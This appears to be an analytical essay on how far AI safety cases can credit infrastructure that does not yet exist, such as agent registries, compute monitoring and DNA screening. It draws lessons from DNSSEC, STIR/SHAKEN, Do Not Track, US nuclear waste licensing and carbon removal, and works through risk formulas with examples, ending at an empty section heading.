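The Domain Name System (DNS) converts a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a computer. DNSSEC, first standardized in 1997, adds signatures to DNS entries so that software can detect a forged address. In *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals*, Misell, Steurer and colleagues (2025) checked 287.6 million domain names and found correct signatures on 5.5 percent. Research from 2017 had found them on 0.6 to 1 percent.

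The owner of a domain name that uses DNSSEC has to manage keys and signatures, but the signatures protect only visitors whose software checks them. Ozment and Schechter cite an estimate that full deployment could double or triple the bandwidth needed by the registries that run domains such as .com, and an expert who saw "no obvious immediate benefits" for the registries.

A signing error can also make a site unreachable. Misell and colleagues found 640,000 names with faulty signatures, about one for every 25 correctly signed names. Trammell (2019), in *Optional Security Is Not An Option*, lists the base-rate fallacy among the reasons optional security is hard to deploy. If forgeries are rare, most failed checks come from mistakes, and software that enforces the checks mostly blocks honest sites.

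Adoption is much higher where companies turn DNSSEC on for their customers by default, as Google Domains (since taken over by Squarespace) and the French company OVH do. About 45 percent of the names at each are correctly signed, compared with 0.2 percent at GoDaddy, the largest provider in the survey. The two companies handle about 4 percent of the names surveyed but more than a third of the correctly signed ones.

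Misell and colleagues think discounts also help. The registry for Swiss names offers a discount of one franc a year for each signed name, and six of the top 20 companies publishing the records needed for automatic set-up are Swiss. But unlike most registries, the Swiss one also accepts automatic set-up, which could explain why so many are Swiss even without the discount.

In 2006 Ozment and Schechter expected DNSSEC to become widespread among those who would benefit, because of subsidised software, rules for US government agencies and new features that depended on DNSSEC. They did not predict how fast it would spread. Nineteen years later, about 94 percent of the names surveyed still had no working protection. Their model explains the slow start well, but it did not show how large a push DNSSEC would need.

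### Phone calls that lose their signature

People who adopt a system may get nothing from it if another required part is missing. Misell and colleagues found 3.1 million domain names with signatures that visitors' software ignores, because the registry has no matching record. The owner often has to copy that record by hand from one company's website to another's. More than a third of these names belong to customers of the website builder Wix, which may be running a test.

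Telephone companies have a similar problem with STIR/SHAKEN, a system meant to stop callers from faking their numbers. The caller's phone company signs a statement about whether the caller may use the number, and the recipient's company checks it. In December 2019, Congress passed a law requiring the system, and the FCC gave large phone companies until 30 June 2021 to use it on the internet-based parts of their networks.

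The signature travels in the data that sets up an internet-based call. Older telephone networks have nowhere to put it, so a single old network along the route drops it. Suppose each call crosses three networks, and each network has an 80 percent chance of being able to pass the signature on. The signature then arrives in 0.8³, or about 51 percent, of calls, even if every caller's phone company signs.

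The recipient's company then can't tell whether an unsigned call is fraudulent or just came through old equipment. Ozment and Schechter describe this problem for any system that adds signatures to an existing network. Recipients who accept unsigned messages lose most of the benefit, but rejecting them cuts off everyone who hasn't joined. Thaler adds that attackers can choose the weaker system while both are in use. A fraudster could route calls through an old network, and the company that owns it would have to pay for an upgrade that mainly protects other companies' customers.

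### A signal that websites could ignore

Do Not Track reached most web users but changed very little. Privacy researchers proposed the browser setting in 2009, Firefox added it in 2011, and other major browsers soon followed. When a user turned it on, their browser sent a signal with every request, asking websites not to track them across the web. Users could send the signal for free, but a website that obeyed it could lose advertising income.

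No general law required websites to obey Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked them not to track the user. A 2013 California law only required them to disclose how they responded. A working group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, spent years working out how websites should respond, but closed in January 2019 without getting them to adopt its answer. Firefox removed the setting in 2025.

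A later signal, Global Privacy Control, does much the same job with nearly the same technology, but California treats it as a legally binding request not to sell a person's data. Websites that ignore it can therefore be penalized. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it of, among other things, ignoring the signal.

### Four questions for a reviewer

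Thaler recommends that anyone planning a new protocol explain the incentives of every party involved, and warns that wishful thinking can distort the analysis. Someone reviewing a safety case can ask four questions about any system it depends on:

1. Who pays for it?
2. Who gains from it if nobody else joins?
3. Who can compel others to join, and to act on what they receive?
4. What happens when only some have joined?

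| | Provenance labels | Compute monitoring | Agent registries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | AI companies and platforms | Chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers | Whoever runs the agents, and websites that check them |
| Who gains alone? | A news outlet can show that its pictures are unaltered; a platform gains little | Chip owners get performance data from Nvidia's tool; developers gain little from reporting | A company can track its own agents, but gains little from registering them with outsiders |
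| Who can compel? | The EU for AI companies; California for large platforms from January 2027 | Governments, and Nvidia for its own chips | Nobody yet |
| What happens at partial coverage? | Fraudsters use tools that add no mark | Developers can train on untracked chips | Victims can trace honest mistakes but not fraud |

Chip location has the best prospects of these, at least for new Nvidia chips. Nvidia has combined it with a service that customers may want anyway, a strategy Ozment and Schechter call bundling. Nvidia can also set conditions for companies that buy its products. These advantages don't extend to monitoring what the chips compute.

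The pressure that got websites to adopt HTTPS will be harder to apply to people who make fakes. A browser can immediately detect whether a site uses HTTPS, but a platform often can't tell that an unmarked picture should have had a mark.

Websites have the same difficulty with unregistered agents. Companies may still adopt agent credentials internally, and internal use sometimes spreads. Businesses, for example, first bought fax machines to connect their own offices. Many companies also used IPsec, an encryption standard, for their private networks, but Ozment and Schechter found that this did nothing to spread it elsewhere. Agent credentials look more like IPsec for now, because each company keeps its own list.

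Thaler and Aboba would wait five to ten years before judging that an average protocol had failed. Work on Content Credentials began in 2021, and cross-company agent registries are still proposals, so it is too early to conclude that either has failed.

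## What happened when regulators accepted a promise of future infrastructure?

Regulators often have to decide before anyone knows whether promised infrastructure is late or will never be built. The United States licensed commercial nuclear reactors with no permanent place for their waste, expecting the federal government to build one. In 1984 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the reactors, found "reasonable assurance" that an underground repository would be open by 2007–09. As of 2026, the country has no such repository and is not building one. Most of the used fuel has stayed at the power plants, in storage that the NRC considers safe. The missed date has so far cost taxpayers billions of dollars but has not caused a disaster.

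### Fuel that was supposed to leave

After four to six years in a reactor, uranium fuel can no longer produce power efficiently. When operators remove it, it is radioactive enough to kill a person nearby within minutes. They put it in a deep pool beside the reactor and can later move it to dry casks, which are large concrete and steel containers that need no pumps to stay cool.

Most American nuclear plants running in the 1970s had small pools for spent fuel because their designers expected the fuel to leave soon, either for permanent disposal or for a reprocessing plant that would extract reusable uranium and plutonium. Neither destination was available, and in 1977 President Carter suspended commercial reprocessing indefinitely because of the risk that plutonium would spread. *State of Minnesota v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979), a ruling by the federal appeals court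 in Washington, describes the effect on two plants. Vermont Yankee had room for 600 fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods) and would have had to shut down in August 1978. The two reactors at Prairie Island in Minnesota shared a pool for 198 assemblies and would have had to close by the following spring.

Both operators asked the NRC to let them pack the assemblies more closely, which would give Vermont Yankee enough room until 1987 and Prairie Island until 1982. Opponents asked what would happen when the plants' licences expired, between 2007 and 2009. If nobody had built a place to take the fuel, the plants might become permanent waste stores, and the NRC had never assessed them for that purpose.

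An NRC appeal board considered the question already settled by NRC policy. In 1977 the NRC had rejected a petition from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, to stop licensing reactors until it had established that permanent disposal would be safe. The NRC replied that it "would not continue to license reactors if it did not have reasonable confidence" in eventual safe disposal. The appeal board applied that statement to both plants. Commissioner Bradford objected that nobody had tested it in an evidentiary hearing. In safety-case terms, the board had used an assumption from one document as evidence in another.

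### Where the date came from

In May 1979 the D.C. Circuit sent the matter back to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide whether there was reasonable assurance that somewhere else could take the fuel by 2007–09 and, if not, that it could stay safely at the plants after that. The judges let the operators expand their pools in the meantime, because cancelling the permits would in effect have closed the plants. The environmental group then asked the NRC to halt all reactor licensing, and it declined (NRC, 1979).

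The court took the years 2007–09 from the two plants' licences. The argument depended on having a repository by then, but the dates were not based on how long one takes to build. The NRC still predicted in its response that a repository would be available by 2007–09.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had some grounds for accepting the promise of a repository. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 had set up a federal programme with milestones and funding, and the Department of Energy, which was to build the repository, aimed to open it sooner than the Commission expected. But the commissioners disagreed about how much this proved, and they attached their separate views to a 1983 draft of the decision, *Rulemaking on the Storage and Disposal of Nuclear Waste*. The chairman, Nunzio Palladino, wrote that the department's programme alone might not have convinced a majority that the repository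 would be ready in time, and that the new law had strengthened the case.

John Ahearne thought the law was a weak basis for confidence because Congress had barely passed it, in the last hours of a session, and could change its mind at any time. He also noted that agencies and others had often missed deadlines Congress set. R Street's later count of missed deadlines supports that point.

In answer to the court's two questions, Victor Gilinsky wrote that "one cannot count on" a repository by 2007–09, but that the plants could safely store the fuel for an extended period after they closed. But he considered this storage a poor arrangement, because utilities are in business to sell power and some might lose interest in old fuel at a site that no longer produced power.

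The final decision of August 1984 contained five findings, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2014) reproduces:

1. Safe disposal in an underground repository is technically feasible.
2. At least one repository will be available by 2007–09, with enough room for each reactor's fuel within 30 years after its licence expires.
3. Operators will manage the waste safely until then.
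4. Fuel can stay in storage safely for at least 30 years after a reactor's licence expires.
5. More storage will be available if operators need it.

Finding 2 is the external dependency, and finding 4 is the fallback. Without finding 2, the argument still covers the first 30 years after a licence expires, but not the thousands of years in which the fuel remains dangerous. The claim about the waste's whole life therefore depended on the repository, which only added margin in the early decades.

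Because of the findings, the NRC also no longer had a legal duty to examine long-term storage when it licensed a particular reactor, and opponents could not raise the subject in that reactor's licensing hearings.

### An opening date that receded

| Year of forecast | Expected opening | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1985 | 8 |
| 1984 | 2007–09 | 23 to 25 |
| 1990 | By 2025 | Up to 35 |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | No date |
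| 2014 | 2048 | 34 |

The forecasts for 1984, 1990 and 2010 are NRC findings. The 2048 date comes from the Department of Energy's plans. The 1985 date was the goal of one of the department's predecessors, according to testimony quoted in the Second Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978). The project's target date was 8 years away in 1977 and 34 years away in 2014.

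The problem was visible by 1990, when the NRC reviewed its 1984 findings and moved the latest date in its finding back by 16 years, from 2009 to 2025. The NRC had intended to review its findings at least every five years, but regular review did not solve the problem. In 1999 it concluded that events had confirmed its findings. It did not work out in either review what would happen if the government never built a repository.

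Congress had narrowed the search in 1987 to a single site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where political and legal opposition delayed the project. The Department of Energy gave up its licence application after about 20 years of work. In December 2010 the NRC replaced its date with a finding that enough repository space would be available "when necessary". Readers could have seen in 2009 that the 1984 finding was wrong, but the new finding set no deadline to check it against. The NRC also doubled the period for which it considered storage safe after a reactor's licence expires, from 30 years to 60.

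### Why a court rejected the finding

New York and three other states challenged the 2010 decision, along with environmental groups and the Prairie Island Indian Community, whose land is near the Minnesota plant. The D.C. Circuit overturned the decision in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012).

The judges ruled against the NRC because it had not examined the environmental effects of failing to build a repository. They also doubted that the government could overcome the political obstacles to building one, but they did not base their ruling on that doubt. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, an agency has to consider both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. It may ignore the consequences only if the harm is so "remote and speculative" that its probability is effectively zero. Reasonable assurance that something will be built does not meet that test,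 because there can still be a substantial chance that it won't be.

The NRC replied that it had already published a table of the environmental effects of producing and disposing of nuclear fuel. The judges pointed out that the NRC had assumed there would be a repository when it compiled the table, so the table could not show what would happen without one. They wrote that the NRC "apparently has no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic repository".

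The judges also found the evidence for the fallback too weak. To justify 30 more years of storage, the NRC had argued that past leaks from fuel pools had done negligible near-term harm to health. The judges replied that those leaks might have been harmless because of where they happened, or by luck, and that the NRC had to look at the additional years. They also said the NRC could not rule out future leaks by pointing to its inspections, because that amounted to saying that leaks would not occur because the NRC was "on duty". The NRC had estimated the probability of fires in the pools but not their consequences.

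This part of the ruling matters for any safety case with a fallback. Operators had designed the pools to hold fuel for a short time, then packed them more densely when the fuel could not leave. Each delay to the repository made the safety case rely more on the storage, so evidence that had been sufficient for a short wait was no longer enough.

In August 2012 the NRC stopped issuing reactor and storage licences that depended on the overturned decision, but it kept reviewing applications. The replacement rule took effect in October 2014.

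### Planning for no repository at all

For the 2014 rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission analysed three possibilities instead of continuing to rely on a prediction. A repository might open within 60 years after a reactor's licence expires, within 160 years, or never. The Commission considered the first most likely and the last unlikely.

If no repository ever opens, operators would keep the fuel in dry casks and, about once a century, replace the casks and rebuild both the storage sites and the facilities for moving fuel between casks. The NRC concluded that even doing this indefinitely at the plants would have small effects on public health and most of the environment. The main exception was damage to historic and cultural sites, which could be large if builders disturbed the ground.

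This analysis assumes that somebody will inspect the casks, pay for new ones and enforce the rules for as long as the fuel is dangerous, though it no longer depends on a repository. The NRC calls this the continuation of "institutional controls" and lists it among its key assumptions. Gilinsky doubted in 1983 that every utility would stay attentive after its plant closed. Ahearne was willing to speak with some precision about the next 50 to 100 years, but thought that implying certainty beyond that was "really not justified".

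The NRC had therefore exchanged its dependence on a planned repository for dependence on a regulator and casks that already exist. This is a better starting position because people can check whether the regulator and casks are still working and respond if they begin to fail. But they would have to keep working for much longer than any regulator has existed.

Several states and environmental groups sued again. In *State of New York v. NRC* (2016), the D.C. Circuit upheld the rule, finding that the NRC had now considered the chance that nobody would find a site. The judges told the challengers they could take their concerns to Congress, according to Nuclear News' *Court upholds continued storage rule* (2016).

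The rule may have made a repository less urgent. In 1977 the NRC implied that it would stop licensing reactors if it lost confidence in disposal, which gave the nuclear industry a reason to press for a repository. Since 2014, the NRC's environmental reviews have been able to allow for the possibility that one is never built. The NRC wrote that it was not endorsing indefinite storage at the plants, but its analysis makes that outcome easier to accept.

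### Who paid for the delay

The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites in the United States* (2026) counts 80 sites that store spent fuel or other highly radioactive waste, 26 of which no longer have an operating reactor. Joule Post's *95,000 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Sit in Pools and Casks* (2026) puts the country's spent fuel at more than 95,000 metric tons, which exceeds the legal limit of 70,000 tons for Yucca Mountain. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that Congress refused to fund the Yucca Mountain programme for 2018, 2019 and 2020, and that nobody has requested money for it since.

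In July 2026 the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026) named Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho as possible hosts for industrial sites that could make fuel, reprocess it and dispose of it. The memorandums the states signed are not binding, according to Orrick's *DOE Selects Five Finalist States for Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses* (2026), and any hosting agreements will come later. A repository at one of these sites is therefore "only proposed", one of the four states of a dependency.

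Finland licensed the world's first permanent repository in October 2026, but the repository has not yet opened. The license supports the NRC's first finding, that disposal is technically feasible. The second finding failed mainly for political reasons. The NRC acknowledged in 2014 that technical knowledge alone is not enough to gain the public acceptance a repository needs.

The NRC could not ensure that the repository would be built. The Department of Energy had to build it, Congress had to fund it, and opponents in politics and the courts could delay it. Reactor owners had even less control, but they had contracts that required the department to take their spent fuel in return for fees. When the department failed to take it, they sued. By the end of September 2025, the federal government had paid them $12.2 billion in settlements and judgments.

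People who live near the plants had no such contracts. They couldn't challenge the NRC's forecast in a single reactor's licensing case, so they had to challenge the general finding in court. The Prairie Island Indian Community was still doing so more than 30 years after the plant next door had asked for a bigger pool. Its members bear more of the risk of a fuel leak or fire than the taxpayers who fund the settlements.

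### Would waiting have meant no reactors?

The regulators' main defence is that the country would have had no nuclear power if they had waited for a finished repository. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, accepted this argument in 1978 when it upheld the NRC's refusal to halt licensing. The judges wrote that no commercial reactor would have been operating if regulators had read the law as the environmental group did. Congress had known since hearings in 1959 that nobody had found a permanent way to dispose of the waste, and it let licensing continue. Today 95 reactors generate about 20 percent of American electricity.

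The NRC also had a sensible point about timing. A new reactor needs somewhere to cool its spent fuel from the first refuelling, and the NRC checked those arrangements before it issued a licence, but the reactor does not need a repository for decades. A regulator that requires everything to be ready on the first day may block a useful system over something the system will not need until much later.

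This justifies licensing reactors before a repository exists, but not forecasting an opening date without also examining what happens if the forecast is wrong. Under Gilinsky's approach, the NRC could have licensed the same reactors because storage was safe, while telling the public that a repository might not open on time. The 2014 rule is close to that position.

The argument for falling back on dry storage would have been harder to defend in 1983, when it too was short of evidence. Commissioner James Asselstine noted at the time that the finding on dry storage relied heavily on material from outside the official record, and he asked for comments on whether it had an adequate technical basis. By 2014, operators had decades of experience with dry casks, so the NRC had much better support for the same argument.

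### How much time would AI allow?

The nuclear regulators had a long time to correct their mistake because spent fuel stays in known places and changes slowly, and an operator whose pool is filling up can buy casks. The NRC first published its finding in 1984, and the court overturned the last version 28 years later. During those years, the fuel remained in storage that mostly worked.

Some AI systems would allow far less time. Suppose a developer expects every DNA supplier to be screening orders within two years, so it publishes the weights of a model that gives real help with biological weapons. People can copy the model on the first day. If the screening comes late, the developer can't withdraw the copies or contain them in the meantime, as casks contain spent fuel. The court challenge to the 2010 finding was fairly quick, but it still took about 18 months. Downloadable models trail the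 best closed ones by much less than that, so a similar challenge to a developer's decision could end long after the capability had spread.

Other AI systems are easier to correct than a reactor. If the promised registry does not appear, the developer of an agent that writes to strangers can stop the messages by suspending the agent, whereas a utility that closes a reactor still has all its spent fuel. But the developer first has to notice that something is wrong, which Anthropic was slow to do in the Philadelphia case.

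AI infrastructure might also be built sooner than a nuclear waste repository. The NRC considers 25 to 35 years a reasonable time to choose a site for a repository, license it and build enough of it to accept waste. A registry is mostly software and needs no site or construction licence.

The repository, however, had much stronger backing than most AI infrastructure has today. A federal law required a repository programme and made one department responsible for it, and reactor owners were paying fees towards the cost. A public registry of AI agents, for example, has no such law or funding.

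## How much safety can be credited to infrastructure that may never arrive?

A safety case can claim no credit today for infrastructure that isn't working yet, however firm the promise to build it. It can claim some credit for later years, depending on how much harm the infrastructure would prevent, how many dangerous cases it would reach, and how likely it is to be working by then. A short formula combines these factors into an average, but that average can hide a substantial chance of having no protection.

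### The formula

Let R₀ be the yearly risk without the infrastructure, e the share of that risk the infrastructure removes where it is present, and c its coverage. Once it operates, the yearly risk is

R₀ × (1 − e × c)

Let F(t) be the chance that it operates by year t. The expected risk in year t is then

R₀ × (1 − e × c × F(t))

and the credit is the amount subtracted, R₀ × e × c × F(t).

Suppose a company wants to release an AI system with a 4 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a major accident, but will accept a risk of at most 1 in 1,000 a year. A planned network would prevent 90 percent of these accidents wherever it operated. The 1 in 1,000 limit is hypothetical because AI developers have no common one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unanswered question how to make developers' criteria for acceptable risk more consistent.

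| Coverage | Yearly risk per 1,000 once the network operates | Within the limit of 1? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | No |
| 50% | 2.2 | No |
| 83% | About 1 | Just |
| 100% | 0.4 | Yes |

The company needs to remove three-quarters of the risk, so coverage must be at least 0.75/0.9, or about 83 percent. If the network prevented only 70 percent of accidents where it operated, even full coverage would leave a risk of 1.2, and the case would fail.

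Coverage here must mean the share of the risk that the network reaches. If 90 percent of DNA suppliers screen their orders but attackers seek out the rest, c is far below 0.9. For V2V radios, by the pair formula, 83 percent coverage requires radios in 91 percent of cars.

### Ten years of waiting

A system used for ten years without the network accumulates risk each year. Adding up the yearly risks is accurate enough when they are this small. At 4 in 1,000 per year, the ten-year risk is 40 in 1,000 by addition and 39.3 in 1,000 by the exact calculation.

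| When the network reaches full coverage | Ten-year risk per 1,000 | Within the limit of 10? |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 4 | Yes |
| After five years | 22 | No |
| Never | 40 | No |

If the network arrives after five years and then works exactly as planned, the company still ends up at more than twice its limit of 10. It would stay within that limit only if full coverage arrived within about 20 months. American railroads finished positive train control five years after their first deadline.

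When the arrival date is uncertain, F(t) changes from year to year. Suppose the network's chance of operating is zero in the first year and rises by 20 percentage points a year to 80 percent in the fifth, where it stays. The expected ten-year risk is 18.4, which also fails. An optimistic forecast for the later years cannot offset the risk from the early ones, when F(t) is low and the system is already in use.

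### What the average hides

Now suppose the company believes there is a 90 percent chance that the network already operates at full coverage. The expected risk is 4 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or 0.76, which is within the limit. But the actual risk is either 0.4, if the network is operating, or 4, four times the limit, if it is missing. The 10 percent chance that it is missing accounts for more than half of the expected risk.

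The formula also treats c and F(t) alike. A network that is certain to reach 83 percent of the risk gets the same score as one with an 83 percent chance of reaching all of it, even though the second has a 17 percent chance of protecting nobody.

Running the system for longer does not even out the risk, because if the network never arrives, every year has a risk of 4. Over ten years, the company has a 90 percent chance of a total risk of 4 and a 10 percent chance of a total risk of 40. The average is 7.6, which is below the limit of 10.

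In this example the company could find out whether the network operates. A 90 percent chance that something exists today usually means that nobody has checked. If the network has only been promised, F is zero today and the current risk is 4, whatever the forecast for next year.

### When an average is fair

Deciding by the average is reasonable when the harms are recoverable and there are enough independent cases for good and bad luck to balance. Suppose a company runs booking agents in 100 cities, each with its own complaints service, and each service independently has a 90 percent chance of working. About 90 cities will be protected. The total number of unwanted bookings will be close to the average, and the company can refund them. People in the other ten or so cities still bear more of the risk, so the company should know which cities those are.

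If all 100 cities depend on one national service, either all of them are protected or none are. The average is the same, but it no longer describes a likely outcome.

Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), lets manufacturers calculate the average probability of a dangerous failure per flight hour. But a backup system can fail without the crew noticing, and the aircraft may then make many flights in which one more failure would cause a disaster. If this is rare, the average probability over all flights can still be low. In 2024 the FAA added explicit limits on such hidden faults, according to MathPages, a technical website. The new limits apply to newly certified aircraft (AIN (2024)). FAA (2006) had already noted that the agency's advisory groups gave varying recommendations on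 the safety of critical systems.

The FAA also forbids designs in which a single component's failure can cause a catastrophe. A manufacturer can't satisfy that rule by showing that the average risk is low. An AI safety case that relies on one unbuilt registry to prevent a catastrophe would fail a similar test.

Irreversible harm is the clearest reason to look beyond the average outcome, because a company that loses the bet can't use later successes to repair the damage. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic wants developers whose AI systems have extensive access to sensitive assets to argue strongly that those systems will not carry out sabotage that "irreversibly and substantially" raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

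### Climate plans that count on carbon removal

Climate policy is the best-studied case of relying on protection that may not arrive. Many plans for limiting global warming assume that people will later remove large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, for example by planting forests or capturing it with machines and storing it underground. The more removal a plan assumes, the more slowly it can cut emissions now.

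*Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios* (Grant, Hawkes and colleagues, 2021) used a model of the global energy system to find the cheapest way to limit warming to about 1.75 °C. In the model's results, emissions in 2030 were 28.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if large-scale carbon dioxide removal was assumed to be available, and 12.1 billion if no removal was.

They then gave removal an 80 percent chance of becoming available after 2030 and a 20 percent chance of failing. The model's result was about 12 billion tonnes, almost the same as with no removal, whereas weighting the two figures by these odds would give roughly 25 billion. If emissions fall slowly and removal then fails, the target cannot be met in the model, so even a modest chance of failure largely determines the result.

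With a 2 °C target, a failed bet on removal is expensive but doesn't put the target entirely out of reach, and the same uncertainty changes the model's results less. Across Grant and colleagues' scenarios, a 20 percent chance of failure raised the cuts needed in 2030 by 3 to 17 billion tonnes. They also ran a version for cautious decision-makers, which minimises the average cost plus a penalty for how widely the cost varies. In that version, greater caution strengthened the case for early cuts.

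The model's behaviour suggests that an average can account for irreversible harm if it includes the whole loss. The yearly limit in the invented example does not include the whole loss, because it counts accidents regardless of whether anyone can recover from them.

Caution about removal also raises costs. Meeting the 1.75 °C target without removal cost about 3 percent of global economic output over the century, compared with 1 percent with it. Costs peaked at 5 to 6 percent in the mid-2030s.

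*The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer methods, such as machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, remove about 2 million tonnes a year. The most ambitious scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5 °C need 70 million tonnes a year by 2030. Projects operating or under construction would reach only 8.4 million, and companies have built just 20 percent of planned capacity in recent years.

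### Do people take more risk because they expect protection?

The formula so far treats R₀ as fixed, but a promise of protection can raise it. Economists call this moral hazard. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument* gives the example of a shopkeeper who may be less careful about locking up if he has good insurance against theft. In climate policy, researchers call it mitigation deterrence when people reduce or delay emissions cuts because they expect another remedy, such as carbon removal.

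Suppose the company in the invented example spends less on its own safeguards because it expects the network, and R₀ rises from 4 to 5. If the network arrives at full coverage, the risk is 0.5 and little harm results. If it never arrives, the risk is 5, and the public is worse off than if nobody had promised a network. With a 90 percent chance of arrival, the average risk is 0.95, just within the limit, even though the underlying risk has risen by 25 percent.

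Repeated promises can do more damage than a single one. Grant and colleagues modelled a future in which large-scale carbon removal is always ten years away, and governments put off emissions cuts each decade because they expect removal to arrive in the next. In that scenario, emissions exceeded the budget for 1.75 °C by more than 400 billion tonnes, and warming passed the target by about 0.3 °C.

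That scenario shows what would happen if governments behaved this way, not that they do, but there are real examples. Governments approved new coal plants as "carbon capture and storage ready", which in practice required some spare space for equipment that might come later, according to Green Alliance's *Wishful thinking about carbon removal is slowing down climate action* (2020). Kenneth Möllersten and Michael Obersteiner, who proposed in 2001 that burning plant matter for energy could remove carbon overall, now warn that relying on removal makes people overconfident and delays emissions cuts. Environmental Change Institute's *The scientists who popularized carbon capture have a warning about it* reports that they meant removal to cancel out past emissions, never to substitute for using less fossil fuel.

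Measuring how often promises have this effect is much harder. *Navigating the ‘moral hazard’ argument in synthetic biology’s application* finds the evidence on the frequency of moral hazard difficult to interpret. Survey respondents may predict their own behaviour poorly or have reasons to misstate it. Moral hazard does not appear everywhere in insurance markets, although insurers design their policies to discourage it. A reviewer therefore has no standard figure to add to R₀, but can ask whether the developer weakened or postponed any safeguard because it expected the infrastructure.

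A developer's promise to both use existing safeguards and build the planned infrastructure may not be enough. Markusson, in *Beyond doing both*, argues that the common promise to pursue carbon removal and emission cuts together does little to prevent delay. He recommends making clear that removal can play only a relatively minor part. A safety case could similarly state how much of the risk reduction comes from safeguards that already work.

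### Several dependencies at once

Safety arguments often need more than one piece of infrastructure. Suppose the network in the example needs a registry, a reporting service and a new legal power, and each has an 80 percent chance of arriving. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three arrive is 0.8³, or 51 percent. The expected yearly risk is then about 2.2, more than twice the limit. Each would need a 94 percent chance of arriving for the expected risk to meet the limit.

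The three pieces of infrastructure are unlikely to arrive or fail independently if one government is responsible for all of them. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance that a new government cancels all three. For each to have an 80 percent chance of arriving overall, it must have a 94 percent chance if the government does not change.

| Outcome | Independent | With the shared political risk |
|---|---|---|
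| All three arrive | 51% | 71% |
| None arrives | 0.8% | 15% |

The shared risk helps an argument that needs all three, because the failures now tend to happen together, which makes it more likely that none of them fails. It badly hurts an argument that needs only one and treats the others as backups, because the chance of having no protection rises from less than 1 in 100 to about 1 in 7.

This calculation assumes that the 80 percent estimates already allow for a change of government. If the author left the election out of those estimates, the 15 percent risk is additional, and the chance that all three arrive falls from 51 to 44 percent.

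Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example with backups in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safety techniques each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, the chance of all ten failing together is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10 percent, and nine of the techniques add no protection. The paper compares seven ways of making AI systems behave as intended and tentatively concludes that many of them can fail under the same conditions.

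Safety mechanisms in physical systems can also share hidden causes of failure. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes a bomb with four safety mechanisms that fell from an aircraft as it broke up. The fall disengaged one mechanism, and the break-up made two others ineffective. Someone who had multiplied the four failure rates as if they were independent would have greatly underestimated the danger.

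Carbon removal projects can fail together for a shared reason, and so can pieces of AI infrastructure. Edwards and colleagues found that Microsoft had bought 82 percent of the credits for removal by newer methods, so many seemingly separate projects depend on one customer. Microsoft has recently adjusted the pace of its purchases, and the United States has been dismantling climate policies. Several pieces of the infrastructure that an AI safety case relies on could likewise depend on one legislature, one chip maker or one AI model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that the errors of different models become more alike as the models become more capable, so shared model errors may become more of a problem as AI improves.

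The FAA counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Under that rule, nobody could claim the 0.8 percent figure for three backups in a safety case without first examining what the backups have in common.

### When withholding a system is riskier

A calculation that considers only the new system can lead to the wrong decision. If the company withholds its system, some customers may use a more dangerous one instead.

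Suppose the alternative's risk is proportional to its number of users, and would be 6 in 1,000 a year if all the company's potential customers used it. If the company withholds the new system and a share d of those customers switch to the alternative, the risk is 6d in 1,000 a year. Releasing the new system without the network creates a risk of 4 in 1,000 a year.

| Customers who would use the alternative | Risk if the company withholds its system | Risk if it releases |
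|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 4 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 4 |

Release reduces total risk only if more than two-thirds of the customers would otherwise use the alternative. The company therefore needs evidence about what customers would do, and it has a commercial reason to overestimate that share. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A rival's system that few people would adopt, or that a regulator is about to stop, does not pose an unavoidable risk.

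Like Google and Anthropic, OpenAI allows for other developers' conduct in its safety requirements. It said in April 2025 that it might adjust them if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the overall risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also said its safeguards would remain more protective. The promise Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was stricter. It committed the company to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

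The comparison is harder for models whose weights anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere, but finds that most evaluations still don't systematically measure how much a model adds. It also says that a comparison on release day doesn't settle how much harm will follow, because users can later retrain the model and weaken its protections. The company can't reverse the release if its estimate of d is wrong.

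Comparisons can also let risk build up across an industry. Each company may correctly say that its new system is only slightly more dangerous than the last one another company released, while the total risk keeps growing. In the example, a release that reduces the risk from 4.8 to 4 still leaves it at four times the limit.

If the network would protect people equally well from both systems, its arrival does not change whether releasing or withholding is better. If 80 percent of customers switch and coverage is full, withholding leaves a risk of 0.48 and releasing leaves 0.4. A developer with good evidence that its rival's system is worse can therefore argue for release without taking credit for infrastructure that does not exist.

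## What should a safety case do about a missing dependency?

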